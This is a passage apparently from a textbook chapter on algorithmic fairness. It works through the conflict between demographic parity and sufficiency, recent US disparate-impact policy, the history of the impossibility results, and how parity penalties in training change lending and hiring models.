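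Selection rates matter at the first step, while the second concerns the link between the test and the work, which is closer to the concerns behind sufficiency. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, says in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" An employer with a selection-rate ratio of 0.70 may therefore be acting lawfully. Equal rates do not guarantee legality either (*Group Fairness Metrics*). The chapter's hiring model, trained on synthetic data, selects 22.6% of men, 14.9% of women and 10.8% of non-binary applicants, for ratios of 0.66 and 0.48 relative to men. Yet its PPV is between 0.77 and 0.82 in all three groups, and its NPV is about 0.95. An agency using the four-fifths rule would investigate this model even though it comes close to satisfying sufficiency.

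An employer that trains a model until selection rates match is using parity as a constraint, which changes who gets the job whether or not the original test was valid. This can be illegal. Since 1991 Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case.

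### US policy in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique by the civil rights coalition The Leadership Conference, says the order directed agencies to give enforcement low priority. On 15 September 2025 the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025). The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds, effective 10 December 2025. The Department of Transportation (2026) did the same, effective 11 June 2026. In lending, the regulator of national banks deleted references to disparate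 impact from its supervisory guidance, according to Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 goes further, declaring the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional on the ground that they press employers to make decisions based on race. It would allow liability only where a disparity points to likely intentional discrimination, and an employer would need to show only that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines in December. The vote, on 8 December, was 2–1 and covered the four-fifths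 rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's published agenda had projected that the change would take effect in January 2027 and would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

None of this repeals the 1991 statute. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, notes that the June opinion leaves Title VII unchanged and that private plaintiffs can still sue. New York's audits are required by city law, which the EEOC cannot rescind. But plaintiffs may find evidence harder to get. Also on 8 December, the EEOC voted to end the annual reports on workers' race, ethnicity and sex that large companies had filed since 1966, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The EEOC's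 chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage discrimination and that investigators can still subpoena the data. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against ending the reports, said discrimination would become harder to prove. An auditor doesn't need outcome data to check parity but does need to know who belongs to which group.

### Careful in one group, careless in the other

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork et al., 2012) warns that an institution could satisfy parity in bad faith, by choosing unqualified members of a group and later using their failures to justify discrimination. Suppose the lender approves 350 people in each group. In Group 1 it picks high scorers, 80% of whom repay. In Group 2 it picks names at random, and 32% repay. Selection rates are equal, but the sufficiency gap is 0.25, and the lender's records make Group 2's approved borrowers look far riskier than they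 would have if the lender had used its scores in that group too. It would then have approved all 200 high scorers and 150 low scorers, and 190 of the 350 would have repaid instead of 112. This can also happen without bad faith, if the lender has less useful data on Group 2.

Supporters of parity can accept the example and also require an accuracy check. Sufficiency needs the same check, as the example of the lender that ignored income records showed. But even with careful selection under parity, 54% of approved borrowers in Group 2 repay, compared with 80% in Group 1. Requiring accuracy therefore prevents careless selection but does not restore sufficiency.

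### Similar people, different decisions

The careful version of the policy also treats people with the same score differently. It rejects 150 high scorers in Group 1, of whom 120 would repay, and approves 150 low scorers in Group 2, of whom 30 will. Dwork and colleagues proposed a different principle, now known as individual fairness, under which similar people should receive similar treatment. If d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and D measures how different their chances of each decision are, then the rule M must satisfy

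D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Individual fairness depends on how one measures similarity. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), Binns argues that individual and group fairness only appear to conflict, and that the disagreement is over Friedler and colleagues' assumptions. If members of one group find it harder to reach a given score, two people from different groups with equal scores are not relevantly alike, and the one who faced more obstacles may deserve the place. Someone who assumes that the records are accurate will treat equal scores as equal merit, and can express that view through individual fairness or through a group criterion such as equal calibration.

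Binns's reply works well for a university looking for talent that poor schools have hidden. It is less persuasive for loans, because borrowers must start repaying next month from their actual income, even if that income is unjustly low.

Conditional demographic parity is a compromise that compares selection rates only among people who share some legitimate characteristic. *Group Fairness Metrics* gives the example of comparing the incomes of men and women who work similar hours. In the chapter's hiring data, the model selects 56% of men with the top test score and 35% of women with the same score, so test scores do not explain the whole disparity. Choosing the characteristic is difficult because hours worked or years of experience may themselves reflect the disadvantage that parity was meant to correct.

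### When selection does harm

The distributive argument assumes that selection benefits the person selected. A borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one who never got the loan. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) study this possibility in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, a separate paper from the one with the sufficiency theorem. In their model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. Their simulations on US credit data use a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150, so the expected change for a borrower who repays with probability ρ is

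75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

The expected change in score is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. In the lender's table, a high scorer can expect to gain 30 points and a low scorer to lose 105. If the lender always approves high scorers first, the average change over all 1,000 members of Group 2 depends on how many of them it approves.

| Loans to Group 2 | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 100 | +3 |
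| 200 | +6 |
| 250 | +0.75 |
| 350 | −9.75 |

If an overcautious lender approved only 100 people in Group 2, raising the number to 200 under a parity rule would double the group's gain. Between 200 and about 257 loans, the group still gains, but less than it would without the rule. Above 257, its average score falls. Liu, Dean and colleagues prove that parity can produce any of these results, depending on the score distributions and on what the lender stands to gain or lose. Equalising true positive rates can also cause harm.

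A lender might also cut loans to Group 1. With the scores in this table, a profit-maximising lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a repayment would meet the rule by approving 200 people in each group. Group 1 would lose 300 loans and Group 2 would gain none. With a finer range of scores, the lender would usually choose an approval rate between the two groups' original rates. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also identifies cases where constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

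The delayed-impact model covers one round of lending and measures only changes in credit scores, so it omits the house or business the loan paid for. It also assumes that failure does serious harm. A default can damage a borrower's credit for years, but an unsuccessful job interview takes up only an afternoon. The distributive case for parity is therefore much stronger for interviews and training places than for large loans.

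## What follows arithmetically when base rates differ

When the lender approved 350 people in each group, its approvals were less reliable in Group 2, even though it selected carefully. A better score could narrow that difference, but because the base rates differ, no score could make the lender's decisions equally reliable in both groups while it approves the same share of each. The same arithmetic gives the smallest discrepancy possible under any rule that approves equal shares.

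### The proof

Suppose that a rule did satisfy both criteria. By demographic parity, it selects the same share μ of each group. By sufficiency, PPV and FOR are also the same in each group. Selected repayers therefore make up μ × PPV of each group, and rejected repayers make up (1 − μ) × FOR. There are no other repayers, so the two groups have the same base rate. Shui and colleagues use essentially this argument for yes-or-no decisions. For a score with any number of values, the base rate of group a is a sum over the values r:

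P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σᵣ P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) × P(R = r | A = a)

For a binary outcome Y, the base rate in group a is P(Y = 1 | A = a), which equals the sum, over each value r of the prediction R, of P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) × P(R = r | A = a). Sufficiency makes the first factor the same for every group, and demographic parity does the same for the second. If both hold, every group has the same base rate (Y ⊥ A), so when base rates differ, at least one of the criteria must fail. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, credits the result to Barocas and colleagues.

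Nothing in the proof assumes that the score is any good. *Machine learning fairness notions* lists an exception for predictions that are independent of the outcome, but this is a mistake. A lottery that approves 35% of each group satisfies parity, yet its winners repay at their groups' base rates of 50% and 32%, so it fails sufficiency. The exception belongs to a different result, about parity and separation, the pair that Bargh and colleagues analyse. Under separation, the selection rate of a group is

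μ = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates common to both groups. If base rates differ, selection rates can match only if TPR equals FPR, which means that the rule selects repayers no more often than non-repayers. A useless classifier can therefore combine parity with separation, but no classifier at all can combine parity with sufficiency.

### Who proved it first

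Researchers on educational testing had most of the necessary ideas by 1971. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that Darlington (1971) rewrote several definitions of a fair test as conditions on correlations. Four of these definitions follow, where ρ(A, R) is the correlation between group and test score and the other correlations are written the same way.

| Definition | Condition | Modern relative |
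|---|---|---|
| Cleary's rule | ρ(A, R) = ρ(A, Y) / ρ(R, Y) | Sufficiency |
| Thorndike's rule | ρ(A, R) = ρ(A, Y) | None in common use |
| No direct effect of group on score | ρ(A, R) = ρ(A, Y) × ρ(R, Y) | Separation |
| No correlation | ρ(A, R) = 0 | Demographic parity |

Thorndike (1971) proposed that the number of people selected from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed. If group and outcome correlate at 0.2, and test and outcome at 0.5, a fair test should correlate with group at 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 or 0, depending on the definition of fairness.

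The first and last conditions can hold together only if ρ(A, Y) is zero, which is the correlational version of the conflict between sufficiency and parity. But the proof that Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute to Darlington concerns Cleary's rule and Thorndike's, which conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or group and outcome are uncorrelated. Darlington mentioned the zero-correlation rule only briefly. He therefore deserves credit for equations that imply the conflict in one step, but not for the theorem in its modern form. Zero correlation is also weaker than independence, and Hutchinson and Mitchell match these conditions to the modern criteria only when the variables are jointly normal. Cole's *Bias in Selection* reports that Darlington rejected all four definitions and recommended that institutions decide openly how much extra value to place on selecting members of a particular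 group.

Two more famous theorems are often cited for the conflict, although they concern separation and sufficiency. Benger and Ligett, for example, cite both for the claim that all three criteria are mutually incompatible. Chouldechova proved that if base rates differ, an imperfect rule with equal PPV cannot also have equal error rates. The proof rests on the equation

FPR = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

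in which the selection rate does not appear. Chouldechova defines demographic parity but then sets it aside as hard to motivate when the task is to predict reoffending. The other theorem, by Kleinberg and colleagues, concerns calibrated scores. As Chouldechova summarises it, such scores cannot also have the same average in both groups among people who reoffend, and the same average among people who do not. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, describe the two results accurately, as a conflict between calibration and equalized odds (another name for separation).

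Perfect prediction removes the conflict between separation and sufficiency, so better data can make that conflict milder, as Miconi (2017) argues in *The impossibility of "fairness"*. Better data cannot do the same for the conflict between parity and sufficiency. Suppose the lender knew exactly who would repay and approved 32% of each group. All approved borrowers would repay. None of the rejected applicants in Group 2 would have repaid, but 180 of the 680 rejected in Group 1 (26%) would have.

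### How large the gaps must be

The proof also shows how far apart the criteria are. Benger and Ligett begin their analysis with the identity used above, which holds for any group and any yes-or-no rule:

π = μ × PPV + (1 − μ) × FOR

If the rule satisfies sufficiency, PPV and FOR are common to both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

μ₁ − μ₂ = (π₁ − π₂) / (PPV − FOR)

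For the lender's original rule this is 0.18 / 0.6 = 0.30, the difference in selection rates in the first table. PPV − FOR cannot exceed 1, so under sufficiency the selection-rate gap is at least as large as the base-rate gap, and it grows as the rule gets less accurate. Under separation, the selection-rate gap is the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, so it shrinks as the rule gets less accurate. Darlington's conditions have the same pattern, with division for Cleary's rule and multiplication for the condition related to separation.

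The parole rule from the first section shows how much this matters for weak predictions. It satisfies separation, with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4 in both groups. It predicts failure for 50% of women and 53% of men, while 50% of women and 67% of men actually fail. A rule that satisfied sufficiency with the same difference of 0.2 between PPV and FOR, such as 0.68 and 0.48, would have to predict failure for 10% of women and 93% of men. If PPV − FOR were smaller than the base-rate gap, no rule that predicted failure for some but not all members of each group could satisfy sufficiency.

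The formula also limits what a lender can do about the four-fifths rule. Under sufficiency, the ratio of selection rates is

μ₂ / μ₁ = (π₂ − FOR) / (π₁ − FOR)

If Group 2 has the lower base rate, the ratio of its selection rate to Group 1's is highest when the false omission rate is zero, when it equals the ratio of their base rates. For the lender, that is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64, so a rule that satisfied sufficiency exactly would fall below 0.80 even if it rejected no repayers. In general, a rule whose predicted positives turn out positive more often than its predicted negatives can satisfy both sufficiency and the four-fifths rule only if the lower base rate is at least four-fifths of the higher.

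Now suppose instead that the rule satisfies parity, so that μ is common to both groups. Writing ΔPPV and ΔFOR for Group 1's figure minus Group 2's, the subtraction gives

π₁ − π₂ = μ × ΔPPV + (1 − μ) × ΔFOR

The two differences on the right cannot both be zero. Because NPV is 1 − FOR, the sufficiency gap is half of |ΔPPV| + |ΔFOR|. Neither weight in the equation is larger than max(μ, 1 − μ), so

sufficiency gap ≥ |π₁ − π₂| / (2 × max(μ, 1 − μ))

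In Benger and Ligett's geometry, each group is a point with its PPV on the horizontal axis and its FOR on the vertical axis. At a given selection rate μ, a group with base rate π can only reach points on the straight line through (π, π) with slope −μ/(1 − μ). Parity gives both groups the same selection rate, so their lines have the same slope. When base rates differ, the lines are parallel and never meet, but sufficiency requires both groups to be at the same point. The lower bound comes from the distance between the lines.

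The bound is highest when the rule selects half of each group, and it then equals the base-rate gap. It falls towards half the base-rate gap as the share selected approaches zero or one. Under parity, the lender therefore has a sufficiency gap of more than 0.09 at any selection rate, and of at least 0.18 if it approves half of each group.

Miconi gives counts from the COMPAS data that allow the same calculation for real predictions. Of 3,695 Black defendants, 51.4% reoffended and the tool classed 58.8% as high risk. Of 2,454 white defendants, 39.4% reoffended and it classed 34.8% as high risk. The base rates differ by 12 percentage points and the selection rates by 24, in the direction one would expect from a tool that roughly satisfies sufficiency. If COMPAS had instead labelled 49% of each group high risk, which was its rate across both groups combined, the sufficiency gap would have been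 at least 0.12. Miconi's own theorem concerns Thorndike's measure, the number of high-risk labels per actual reoffender, rather than parity. Miconi proves that this number must differ between groups when base rates differ and an imperfect rule satisfies sufficiency. In the COMPAS data, it is 1.14 for Black defendants and 0.88 for white defendants.

### Three ways for the lender to reach parity

Where the discrepancy appears depends on how many people the lender approves, so the bound alone does not determine it. The table compares the original rule with three policies that approve equal shares of each group, starting with the highest scorers. In cells with two figures, the first is for Group 1.

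| | Original rule | 20% of each | 35% of each | 50% of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.54 | 0.80, 0.44 |
| FOR | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.425, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 |
| Sufficiency gap | 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Lower bound under parity | – | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy | 80%, 80% | 62%, 80% | 71%, 71% | 80%, 62% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

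The previous section's policy of 350 loans per group approves 35% of each group. It turns away high scorers in Group 1, which raises that group's FOR, and accepts low scorers in Group 2, which lowers that group's PPV. Both predictive values therefore differ between the groups, and the sufficiency gap is well above the minimum.

If the lender approves 20% of each group, everyone it approves is a high scorer, so PPV is 0.80 in both. The conflict then appears only in FOR, since 42.5% of rejected applicants in Group 1 would have repaid, compared with 20% in Group 2. An auditor who looked only at the repayment records of approved borrowers would find equal selection rates and equal PPV, and might conclude that the lender had satisfied both criteria. Those records would not show the difference in FOR, because the lender never observes outcomes for the applicants it rejects.

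Parity is therefore compatible with equal PPV on its own. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that this combination requires the groups' true positive rates to be inversely proportional to their base rates. Here the lender approves 32% of Group 1's repayers and 50% of Group 2's, and 0.32 / 0.50 equals the ratio of Group 2's base rate to Group 1's. The gap between true positive rates grows quickly as base rates move apart. If half of one group and a twentieth of the other repaid, a rule with parity and equal PPV could approve at most a tenth of the first group's repayers.

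If the lender instead approves 50% of each group, it rejects only low scorers, so the false omission rate (FOR) is equal across groups, but only 44% of approved borrowers in Group 2 repay.

All three policies lower accuracy by nine percentage points. The original rule approves 300 more people in Group 1 than in Group 2. To close that gap, the lender must reject high scorers in Group 1, approve low scorers in Group 2, or do some of each, for a total of 300 changed decisions. Each change replaces a decision that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 20% of the time. The 300 changes therefore add 180 expected errors across the 2,000 decisions, however the lender divides the changes between the groups. The division still matters to the lender because it affects the number of defaults, and a default usually costs more than a missed loan. Approving 20% of each group produces 80 defaults,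 while approving 50% produces 380.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a more general limit on accuracy. If a rule selects a share μ of a group whose base rate is π, it must be wrong about at least |π − μ| of the group. Under parity, μ is the same for both groups, so their error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap. For the lender, this limit is 0.18, but the two groups' error rates add up to 0.58 under each of the three policies, so most of the errors come from its weak score. The limit becomes important only when predictions are nearly perfect. It also gives both groups equal weight whatever their size, so the errors it requires may barely reduce overall accuracy if they are concentrated in a small minority.

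### Which definitions fit together

Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, systematically examined combinations of seven definitions for yes-or-no decisions. Each definition requires one statistic to be equal in two groups: the selection rate, the true positive rate, the false positive rate, PPV, FOR, overall accuracy, or the ratio of false negatives to false positives. They count a combination as possible if every cell in both groups' tables of predictions and outcomes can still vary over some range, and if this holds for a range of base rates, not only for equal ones.

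Every pair of definitions passes this test, but only five of the 35 sets of three do, and no set of four does. Seven of the pairs and all five triples, 12 sets in total, cannot be extended with another definition. Equal selection rates, equal PPV and equal FOR fail as a set because their equations together imply equal base rates. Sufficiency requires both equal PPV and equal FOR, so a lender who insists on it can add only equal accuracy, and only for some base rates.

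When base rates differ, demographic parity can be combined with only one other definition at a time, with one exception. It can hold alongside both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, but only if the prediction is independent of the outcome. Defrance and De Bie acknowledge that such a classifier is essentially random, and note that Barocas and colleagues would call the combination incompatible. The lender's three policies each satisfy parity and one other definition. Approving 20% of each group equalises PPV, approving 35% equalises accuracy, and approving 50% equalises FOR.

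The catalogue covers only exact equality. It does not rank the combinations by the losses they cause or by how far the remaining statistics must diverge, so a listed combination may still be a bad choice. For a regulator, it is mainly useful as a warning that no lender can satisfy a rule requiring equal selection rates and equal reliability of both approvals and rejections unless the base rates match.

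### Thresholds can break sufficiency first

So far the lender has started from a rule with no sufficiency gap, so parity could only increase the gap. Most real decision rules already have a gap, because applying a threshold can break sufficiency even when the score is calibrated, as happened with the three-valued score in the first section. In Benger and Ligett's example with FICO credit scores, the most accurate rule based on these scores has a PPV of 0.91 for white borrowers and 0.79 for Black borrowers. The FORs are 0.20 and 0.13, respectively, and the sufficiency gap is about 0.10.

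Hedden's coin example shows that this can happen even when base rates are equal, and parity may help in such cases. Suppose another lender has a calibrated score and two groups, C and D. In each group, 20% of people have the highest score, 40% the middle one and 40% the lowest. The lender first approves everyone who scores above 0.5, then switches to approving the top 20% of each group.

| | Group C | Group D |
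|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.45, 0.25 |
| Base rate | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| *Threshold of 0.5* | | |
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| PPV | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| FOR | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| *Top 20% of each group* | | |
| Selection rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| PPV | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| FOR | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The threshold treats people with equal scores equally but produces a sufficiency gap of 0.225. Group C's middle scorers are just above it, which lowers that group's positive predictive value, and Group D's are just below it, which raises that group's false omission rate. Selecting the top 20% of each group satisfies parity and brings the sufficiency gap to zero, but rejecting Group C's middle scorers lowers overall accuracy from 74% to 70%.

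Equal base rates allow parity and sufficiency to hold together but do not guarantee it. If the lender approved the top 60% of each group, parity would hold, but PPV would be 0.70 in one group and 0.60 in the other, and FOR would be 0.10 and 0.25, for an average gap of 0.125. With equal base rates, parity requires only that these differences cancel when weighted by the approval and denial rates: 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.

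Demographic parity can also reduce the sufficiency gap when base rates differ. If Group D's lowest score and the repayment rate at that score both fall from 0.25 to 0.20, the group's base rate falls to 0.44. The threshold then gives a sufficiency gap of about 0.21. Selecting the top 20% of each group reduces the gap to 0.0125, which equals the lower bound for that selection rate.

One more identity explains why parity reduces the gap here and increases it for the first lender. For any rule, whether or not it satisfies either criterion,

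π₁ − π₂ = μ̄ × ΔPPV + (1 − μ̄) × ΔFOR + Δμ × (mean PPV − mean FOR)

Here Δμ is the difference in selection rates, and μ̄ and the other means are simple averages across the two groups. The last term is the part of the base-rate gap that unequal selection accounts for, and differences in predictive values must account for the rest. In the first lender's original rule, unequal selection accounts for the whole 0.18, so any reduction in Δμ must make the predictive values unequal unless PPV and FOR move further apart. In the altered version of Groups C and D, the base-rate gap is 0.02, but the last term for the threshold is about 0.235. The selection rates are much further apart than the base rates warrant, and the predictive values differ in the opposite direction to offset this. Narrowing the selection-rate gap here reduces that imbalance.

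The identity also applies to partial parity, which rules like the four-fifths test require. If the first lender approved 40% of Group 1 and 32% of Group 2, the ratio of approval rates would be 0.80, the minimum under that test. PPV would be 0.80 for Group 1 and 0.575 for Group 2, FOR would be 0.30 and 0.20, and the sufficiency gap would be about 0.16. This is most of the gap that results from approving 35% of each group, even though the approval rates would still differ.

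When base rates differ, exact parity therefore forces a minimum sufficiency gap, but imposing parity does not always widen a model's existing gap. If that gap is no more than half the base-rate gap, it must widen, because the minimum is always above that level for a rule that selects some people and rejects others. A larger gap may widen or narrow, depending on the model's selection rates and on how scores are distributed within each group.

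## How a demographic-parity penalty changes a trained model

So far the lender has reached parity by changing whom it approves while leaving the scores alone. Developers more often build parity into training, which changes the scores themselves. Unconstrained training looks for the model with the lowest average prediction error. A demographic-parity penalty adds a second quantity to minimise:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × disparity between groups

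The developer chooses the penalty's weight, λ. Training is unconstrained at λ = 0, and larger values allow more prediction error to reduce disparity. The main methods differ in how they measure disparity, and some control much less of the model's behaviour than others.

### Penalising the difference in average scores

The simplest penalty compares the two groups' average scores. Chuang and Mroueh (2021), in *Fair Mixup*, write the objective as

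minimise E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] + λ | E[f(X) | A = 1] − E[f(X) | A = 2] |

where f(X) is the score and ℓ is the loss on one person. Other versions square the difference, which makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the lender's scores start at 0.8 and 0.2, calibrated in both groups, and the model's inputs reveal each applicant's group. With squared error, the best response to the penalty is to lower every score in Group 1 by some amount d and raise every score in Group 2 by d. This adds d² to the prediction loss and cuts the difference in averages from 0.18 to 0.18 − 2d. The total is lowest at

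d = 0.36λ / (1 + 4λ)

At λ = 1, the shift d is 0.072, and the groups' average scores still differ by 0.036. As λ grows, d approaches 0.09 and the difference approaches zero. Group 1's scores approach 0.71 and 0.11, and Group 2's approach 0.89 and 0.29.

A threshold of 0.5 still approves 500 people in Group 1 and 200 in Group 2, because no score has crossed it. The penalty has made the groups' average scores equal without changing any loan decisions, so the sufficiency gap for decisions is still zero. With a finer range of scores, the shift would move some people across the threshold, but equal averages would still not guarantee equal selection rates.

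Equal averages in the training data may also fail to carry over to new applicants. Chuang and Mroueh's remedy, Fair Mixup, blends pairs of people, one from each group, in proportions t and 1 − t. If μ(t) is the average score of the blends, the penalty is the total distance that μ travels as t goes from 0 to 1:

∫ |dμ/dt| dt

If the average rises from 0.4 to 0.7 along the path between the groups and then returns to 0.4, the groups' averages are equal but the penalty is 0.6, the sum of the rise and the fall. The penalty can never be smaller than the difference in averages. Penalising the whole path favours models whose scores change little between the groups, and Chuang and Mroueh expect these models to generalise better to new data.

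### Matching whole distributions

A stricter approach uses a second model, called an adversary, to predict each person's group from the first model's output. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train the two models together. At each step the adversary gets better at predicting the group, while the predictor's weights move against

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

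Here ∇L_P is the gradient of the prediction loss, ∇L_A is the gradient of the adversary's loss, and proj(∇L_P) is the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A. The first term improves the predictions, the second cancels any part of that improvement that would help the adversary, and the third makes the adversary's task harder. If the best possible adversary can predict the group no better with the output than without it, the output is independent of the group. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks seldom meet the assumptions behind their convergence proof.

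Their toy example shows how the penalty changes a model's weights. People belong to group r = 0 or r = 1 with equal probability. A hidden quantity averages 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, and the model receives r and a noisy measurement u of that quantity. The outcome is positive if another noisy measurement is above zero, so the base rates are 50% and 76%. Ordinary logistic regression gives a score that rises with 0.7u + 0.7r. With the adversary, the score rises with 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The weight on r is now negative, which offsets the second group's higher average u. Since u − r has the same distribution in both groups, so does the score. Deleting r from the inputs would not have achieved this, because u alone still differs between the groups.

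Developers can also apply the adversary to the model's internal representation, the set of numbers that a network computes from the inputs before making its prediction. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, give the usual objective:

min over g, h; max over h′: CE(h(g(X)), Y) − λ CE(h′(g(X)), A)

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. The function g produces the representation, h predicts the outcome from it, and h′ is the adversary. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that if the representation has the same distribution in both groups, every classifier that uses only the representation satisfies demographic parity. Having the same distribution is a much stronger condition than having equal selection rates at one threshold.

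Removing information about the group from a network's representation is also hard. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) proves that if each layer of a network maps different inputs to different outputs, the representation contains exactly as much information about the group as the inputs did. This result need not hold for networks that use random noise, rounding or layers that merge different inputs. Even in those networks, a weak adversary may fail to predict the group from the representation when a stronger one would succeed, so a developer cannot assume that a model trained against an adversary satisfies parity.

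Adversarial reweighting changes how much each training example counts without changing the form of the objective. In *Adversarial Reweighting Guided by Wasserstein Distance for Bias Mitigation* (Zhao, Fabbrizzi and colleagues, 2023), members of the smaller group keep a weight of 1. An adversary estimates the Wasserstein distance between the groups' representations, which is roughly the effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The method then gives more weight to members of the larger group who resemble the smaller one, while keeping the larger group's total weight equal to the smaller group's size.

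The paper proves that predictions match when the distance between the smaller group and the *reweighted* larger group, not the original one, reaches zero. The lender could give Group 1's high scorers a weight of 0.4 and its low scorers 1.6, which would reproduce Group 2's mix of 200 high scorers and 800 low scorers. A model trained with these weights could still score everyone as before, and the lender would then approve half of the real Group 1, as before. Reweighting is therefore less closely connected to parity than the other methods.

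### What full success does to a score

Suppose a penalty succeeds completely, so that the score R has the same distribution in both groups. Take the sum over scores that gave each group's base rate in the previous section. Since both groups now have the same mix of scores, subtracting one sum from the other gives

π₁ − π₂ = Σᵣ P(R = r) × [ P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 2) ]

The term in brackets is the difference in outcome rates between people from the two groups who have the same score. Its average over all scores equals the base-rate gap, so the difference must be at least that large at some score, however accurate the model is.

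In Zhang and colleagues' example, everyone with u − r = 0 gets a score of about 0.65. Given how they generate the data, 50% of these people in the first group have a positive outcome, compared with 79% in the second. The difference is smaller at very high and very low scores, and it averages 26 percentage points over all scores, which is the difference between the groups' base rates.

The identity also implies that the expected deviation from sufficiency is at least 2p(1 − p) times the base-rate gap, where p is one group's share of the population. For the lender's two equal-sized groups, this minimum is 0.09. The previous section's minimum for decisions applies at every threshold, because a score with the same distribution in both groups always produces equal selection rates.

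### Discarding information or inferring the group

A model can equalise its scores across groups by giving no weight to features that predict both the group and the outcome. Chuang and Mroueh analyse a model that takes a weighted sum of fixed features. Without a penalty, the weights follow the difference in average features between people with positive and negative outcomes. The squared penalty removes part of the weights' component along the difference in average features between the groups, and removes all of it as λ grows without limit. If the lender's two groups differed only in their average savings, the weight on savings would shrink towards zero. Applicants with the same score would then have different savings, and those in the group with more savings would repay more often. In the extreme case, the model uses no features and gives every applicant the overall repayment rate, 0.41.

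The alternative is to infer each person's group and adjust their score accordingly, as in the lender's shift of d. This usually sacrifices less accuracy. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* notes that the most useful decision rule under parity generally uses group membership both to estimate probabilities and to set thresholds. A penalty that doesn't restrict how the model reaches parity therefore favours models that infer group membership, even if the developer has removed it from the inputs.

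Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that a demographic-parity penalty can make image classifiers encode the protected attribute more strongly. They trained networks on celebrity photographs to predict attributes such as smiling, with a squared penalty on the difference in average scores between groups. For each of 72 pairs of target and protected attributes, they trained networks at 12 values of the penalty weight λ and tested how well a linear classifier could recover the protected attribute from the network's last layer. In 71 pairs, recovery tended to improve as the penalty grew. For networks that predicted whether a person was "attractive", the linear classifier recovered gender with up to 98% accuracy.

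To find out whether the networks used this information, Lohaus and colleagues built an explicit imitation:

adjusted score = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

Here f is an ordinary score for the target, g is an estimate of the person's group, and a₁ and a₂ are constants. This formula matched the penalised network's decisions about as well as retraining the network from a different random starting point did. Replacing each person's g with a typical value for the other group changed up to 30% of decisions for the networks closest to parity, compared with about 7% from retraining alone. The replacement changed few decisions when the task was to predict smiling, where the penalty had reduced the disparity only from 0.15 to 0.10.

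Lohaus and colleagues argue that such models treat people differently because of their group, and so may be unlawful, much like the separate cut-offs that Title VII forbids. They found similar behaviour when they changed training labels instead of adding a penalty, but they do not claim that every parity method works this way. A network whose last layer contains no information about the group cannot adjust its scores by group there, though it might have done so in an earlier layer.

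When the scores reach full parity, outcome rates at the same score differ between the groups by an average equal to the base-rate gap. This average departure from sufficiency is the same whether the model discards savings or adjusts for the group, but the two methods differ in how much accuracy they lose and whose decisions change.

### The cost in accuracy

As the previous section noted, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and its selection rate. Adding the two groups' distances gives a limit that also covers partial parity:

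error₁ + error₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂| − |μ₁ − μ₂|

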